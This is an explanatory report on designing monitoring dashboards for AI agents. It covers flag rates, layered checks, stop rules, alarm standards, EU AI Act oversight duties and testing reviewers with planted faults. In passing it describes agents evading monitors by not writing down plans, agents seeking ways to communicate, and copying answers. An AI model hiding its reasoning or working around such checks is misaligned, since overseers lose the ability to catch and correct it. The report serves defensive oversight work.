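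## How should a dashboard for an AI system present early and late signals?

Planted errors can test both supervisors and the screen they use. But designers first have to decide what to put on that screen, which depends on how many warnings people have time to review.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent tasks a day, and 10 of them are harmful. Its monitor flags 90% of the harmful runs and 2% of the harmless ones. That makes 9 correct flags and about 200 false ones, so only about 4% of the flags are correct. Reviewing them all at ten minutes each takes about 35 hours, more than four people can do in an eight-hour day.

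Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, write that computer security analysts face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss important ones among the false positives. They recommend monitoring high-stakes agents more heavily than low-stakes ones, such as an agent that summarises meeting notes. They also describe software that Anthropic uses to look for policy violations in its models' outputs. Anthropic cut the software's computing overhead from 23% to about 1% by running a check that needs little computation on everything, and a more intensive check only on what the first one flagged.

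### What does a second check add?

The company could do the same with a second check that flags 90% of harmful runs and 5% of harmless ones. If its errors are independent of the first check's, about 8 real flags and 10 false ones remain. The share of flags that are real rises to 45%, and review takes three hours instead of 35. But the company now misses about 2 of the 10 harmful runs a day, one at the first check and about one more at the second.

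The company could instead review every run that *either* check flags, which would catch more harmful runs but take far longer. The table compares these arrangements and shows what happens when the checks make the same mistakes.

| Runs that people review | Flags a day | Share that are real | Hours of review | Harmful runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the first check | 209 | 4% | 35 | 1.0 |
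| Flagged by both, independent errors | 18 | 45% | 3 | 1.9 |
| Flagged by both, when the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 108 | 7% | 18 | 1.9 |
| Flagged by either, independent errors | 699 | 1.4% | 117 | 0.1 |
| Flagged by either, when both miss the same harmful runs | 698 | 1.3% | 116 | 1.0 |

Shared false alarms do the most damage when both checks must flag a run, because the second check then removes few of the first one's false alarms. Shared blind spots do the most damage when a flag from either check is enough. In the last row, the company spends 81 more hours a day on review than with the first check alone and catches no additional harmful runs.

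Two checks that both use an agent's written reasoning will probably miss the same problems, since an agent that never writes down its plan can get past both. It would be safer for one check to use the reasoning and the other to use an action log that the agent can't alter.

A second check also uses up lead time if the agent keeps working while it runs, but it can save more time than it uses. If two reviewers are always on duty and flags arrive at random, each of the 209 flags waits about six minutes on average before anyone opens it. A single reviewer would get to each of the 18 flags left after a second check in less than a minute. A two-minute check therefore gets a real flag to a person sooner, but a check that waits an hour for a late signal does not.

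### Which advice has experimental support?

Experiments give some support for showing rates of change, placing warnings beside the evidence for them and grading warnings by likelihood, but they used simulated plants, cockpits and similar tasks. The case for showing how old readings are, keeping unresolved warnings visible and deciding in advance what should stop an agent comes from accidents and reasoning. Applying any of this advice to AI systems is an extrapolation.

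### Show rates of change

A rate of change shows where a number is heading before it reaches a limit, and rate cues helped students in the trend-graph experiment.

The NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*, which its staff use to review nuclear control rooms, note that an alarm limit close to the normal operating range gives early warning but causes many nuisance alarms. A wider limit reduces nuisance alarms but delays the warning. If neither is acceptable, the guidelines suggest basing the alarm on how fast the value is changing or when it is projected to cross the limit.

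Early signals are noisy, and some hardly respond to the problem. If harmful agent runs double from 10 to 20 a day, the monitor's total rises only from 209 flags to 218. The total varies by about 14 either way by chance, so nobody would notice the rise. The number of flags that reviewers confirm as real doubles from 9 to 18, and if nothing had changed, a count that high would occur by chance on only about one day in 190. A dashboard should plot both the total and the confirmed flags, because the confirmed count is much clearer but arrives later, after someone has reviewed the flags.

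### Put each warning beside data that can test it

Reviewers can check a flag faster if the dashboard shows the passage or action that triggered it and the log entries around it. In the simulated chemical plant, the cry-wolf effect nearly disappeared once students could open an image that showed conclusively whether an alarm was real. An agent's log will rarely be that conclusive, so the benefit is likely to be smaller.

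The NRC wants operators to be able to see the inputs behind a processed alarm, because they will confirm an alarm before acting on it. It also advises keeping data for the same task on one page, so that operators don't have to remember a number from one page while looking at another. To compare the tower's inflow with its outflow, the operator at Texas City would have had to remember one while looking at the other.

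The data shown next to a warning must also be able to confirm it. If an agent is flagged for copying answers, its success rate is a poor choice to show there, because copying raises the success rate. The files the agent opened would be more useful.

In Meyer's 2001 experiment, students found worthless warnings particularly hard to ignore when the warnings were integrated with the data. A company should therefore test each warning on known cases first and remove any that does no better than chance, instead of expecting reviewers to discount it.

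The monitor's verdict could also sway reviewers before they read the log. In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues propose that people record their own view before they see an agent's recommendation, but they did not test this on people supervising agents. A dashboard could do the same with a monitor's flags by showing the log before the verdict. If that adds a minute to each review, reviewing 209 flags a day would take about three and a half hours longer.

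### Grade warnings by likelihood

Graded alarms have had mixed results, but they should help here because the company's two checks produce grades that differ widely in reliability. The dashboard could use red for the 18 runs that both checks flag, 45% of which are harmful, and amber for the 191 that only the first check flags, of which about one (0.5%) is harmful.

Reviewing every amber flag would take 32 hours a day. A company that can't spend that long could review a random tenth of them in about three hours a day. It would find a harmful run only about once every 11 days, but each one would show the company something its second check misses.

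An unlikely problem can be more serious than a likely one. A 0.5% chance that an agent is leaking customers' passwords may deserve attention before a 45% chance that it has posted a message in the wrong internal channel. The NRC ranks alarms by how soon someone must act and how much the problem threatens safety, and it wants each visual code to have only one meaning. If colour shows how likely a problem is, position on the screen, for instance, could show how much harm it would do.

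### Show the age of every reading

A dashboard should show, beside each number, when it was last updated and when the events behind it happened. A lender might calculate its default rate this morning from loans made a year ago. If the label shows only this morning's date, a manager could easily mistake the rate for evidence about the current model.

Signals can arrive in a different order from the events that caused them. Many control rooms mark the alarm that came first, to help operators find the cause of a shutdown. The NRC warns that this works less well when some measurements lag behind others, as temperature and level often lag behind pressure. Similarly, a customer complaint that arrives on Tuesday may concern something an AI agent did before a flag was raised on Monday. The NRC recommends recording when each alarm starts and clears, with all clocks synchronized.

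The dashboard should also show when each monitor last ran. A disconnected monitor, like OpenAI's during the Hugging Face intrusion, produces no flags, so it looks the same as a working one with nothing to report. The NRC wants alarm systems to make their own failures obvious, and cites a 1993 notice about control rooms that lost their alarm displays without anyone noticing. It adds that the traditional test button checks the lamps but not the signal processing behind them. For agents, a better test would send a fake harmful run through the whole monitoring system every hour and raise an alarm if no flag came out.

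The late printer at Three Mile Island and the slow computer at Chernobyl aren't evidence that a label would have helped, and players in the beer game undercounted the beer on order even though it was visible on the board. Greying out a reading until it has had time to respond might work better than a label. Either would add some clutter to the screen but have few other drawbacks.

### Keep unresolved early warnings visible

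An early warning can stop before anyone has found its cause. If OpenAI's May warning about the message board had still been on a shared list in July, the leaders who handled the outage might have asked why agents were looking for ways to communicate.

According to the NRC, new, acknowledged and cleared alarms should look different from each other, and an alarm that clears and comes back should count as new. When software stops minor alarms from flashing during a rush of alarms, it should automatically restart the flashing once operators have dealt with the important ones. Alarms meant for maintenance staff can go to them directly, but operators should still be told about any that affect their own work.

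"Acknowledged" means that someone has seen the alarm, and "cleared" means that the reading is back to normal. Neither state shows whether anyone knows the cause. A dashboard for agents could add a "cause unknown" state that shows who is responsible and the date by which they must decide what to do. Anyone about to start a similar run would see it.

The list could soon become too long to read. If reviewers can't explain 2% of the 209 flags, the list grows by about four entries a day and reaches about 125 after a month. Grouping similar flags would shorten it, and so would letting someone close an entry with a written reason. This advice is plausible but has little evidence behind it, because one incident can't show how often such a list would change a decision.

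### Decide in advance which warnings stop an agent

On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had to decide on the spot whether an alert justified stopping a run. A company can make that decision in a written rule before anyone is under pressure to finish a test.

The rule should depend on how much harm each type of error does. If the company stops every run that the first check flags, it makes about 22 needless stops for each harmful run it catches. This is worthwhile if a harmful run does more than 22 times as much harm as a needless stop. If the company waits until both checks flag a run, that number falls to about 1.2. It could therefore stop an agent at the first flag before irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, and wait for the second check in other cases.

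Pausing an agent disrupts its work less than stopping it. An agent that pauses at the first flag can do no further damage while the second check runs, and it resumes if that check finds nothing. With a two-minute check, the 209 pauses would take up about seven hours of agent time a day, spread over 10,000 runs. But pausing one agent doesn't stop others from acting on messages it has already left for them.

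Stopping the system must itself be safe. At Chernobyl, the emergency shutdown could briefly increase the reactor's power, and an AI agent that halts halfway through moving records between two databases could lose some of them. Engineers should rehearse stopping the system during each type of task.

A written rule would work like the binding orders airline pilots have for collision-avoidance alerts. Manzey and colleagues recommend such orders but did not test them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a person should verify each consequential step before the agent takes it. Yan's participants approved many actions that nobody had asked for, so an automatic pause is probably safer than a request the user can approve in a second. No list of rules will cover every surprise, so the people on duty also need the authority to stop a run for other reasons.

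### How does this compare with alarm standards?

Refineries and chemical plants have two main standards for managing alarms, the American ISA-18.2 and the international IEC 62682. Both use the word "alarm" only for a condition that needs a timely response from an operator. For each alarm, engineers have to write down what could happen if the operator doesn't respond, what the operator should do and how much time the operator has to do it. A dashboard that followed these standards would record a flag that needs no action in a log instead of showing it as an alarm.

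ISA-18.2 treats about 150 alarms a day as acceptable for one operator and about 300 as the most an operator can manage. The monitor's 209 flags fall between those figures, but reviewing them takes 35 hours. A company should therefore count review hours as well as alarms before adopting these limits.

The nuclear guidelines set a stricter goal, the "dark board", on which no alarm is lit when the plant is running normally at full power. But they don't specify how much software should reduce the number of alarms during an upset, so the NRC tells designers to test their system with operators in situations that set off many alarms at once. The guidelines are criteria for reviewers, not legal requirements, and a design can depart from them and still be acceptable.

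O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026), who prepared the current edition of the guidelines, list minor updates to five sections and one new section on how displays and controls work together. They list no changes to the alarm section. The NRC acknowledged in its 2000 study of computer displays that there was too little research on some aspects to support any guidance. Advice in an official document has therefore not necessarily been confirmed by experiment.

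### What does the EU AI Act ask for?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively (consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page). As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system in a safe state.

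Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to stay aware of automation bias, a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since many students in the first life-support experiment followed a wrong diagnosis despite a warning that the aid was imperfect. Seeing the aid fail once had a clearer effect than the warning. Article 14 doesn't mention the opposite problem, in which people discount warnings after too many false alarms. It also sets no detection rate and no method for testing overseers.

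The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can make exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Two people who look at the same poor photograph can miss the same error, just as two automatic checks can.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by EU safety rules. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the same dates and lists areas including employment, education, critical infrastructure and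 access to essential services. The lending model would probably count as high-risk, but a company's internal coding agent might not.

### How can a company test a dashboard with people?

The most direct test is to plant known faults and see what people do, because waiting for real misses would take too long. With one check, about 1 unflagged run in 9,800 is harmful, so someone who reviewed 100 unflagged runs a day would need about three months to find one.

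Suppose a planted fault triggers a flag at 10:00, and after 10:30 it is too late to prevent the damage. A reviewer who stops the run at 10:12 has taken 12 minutes to act, which is 40% of the 30-minute lead time. For every planted fault, the company should record the time to act and the share of lead time used, along with the overall share of faults that people detect. An average can hide the cases that matter most, because a team that uses 40% of the lead time on average may still act too late one time in ten.

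The company also has to count needless stops, since a team that stopped every run would detect every fault. Some test cases should therefore be harmless runs that look suspicious. In others, the early flag should be right while the late signal still looks normal, because that is when people are most likely to dismiss the flag. A few faults should trigger no flag, to show whether people still check for problems without one.

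A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often reviewers detect faults. If they catch 18 of 20 planted faults, their true detection rate could be from about 68% to 99%. If they catch 180 of 200, the range narrows to between 85% and 94%. A company would need roughly 200 planted faults per dashboard to distinguish one with 80% detection from one with 90%, and more if the same few reviewers see all of them.

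Planting ten harmful runs a day would double the share of flags that are real, from about 4% to 8%, and people respond more readily to warnings that are more often real. Planting one a day would hardly change the share, but it would take more than six months to reach 200 planted runs. Simulated sessions are faster, although people may be more alert in a short session than at work. The planted runs must not cause real harm, so they should be recordings or run on isolated computers.

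Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors "canaries" and suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also suggest tracking how long people spend on each review. If the average falls from ten minutes to four while the approval rate stays the same, reviewers may be paying less attention or may have got better at the job. The reviewers' results on canaries can help show which.

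Mitchell and colleagues point out that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, which a manager could later use to judge performance, and that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim for it. Reviewers who learn what the planted faults look like could get very good at finding them without getting better at finding real ones. The company would have to keep inventing new kinds of planted faults, and it could copy one from each real incident.

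Testing should continue after the dashboard is in use. NRC's *NUREG-0711, Rev. 2*, an older guide to reviewing nuclear control room projects, lists human performance monitoring as one of its 12 elements, alongside checks on the design itself. Continued testing matters more for AI systems, because a new model may behave in ways unfamiliar to both the monitors and the reviewers, and a detection rate measured on the old model may no longer hold.
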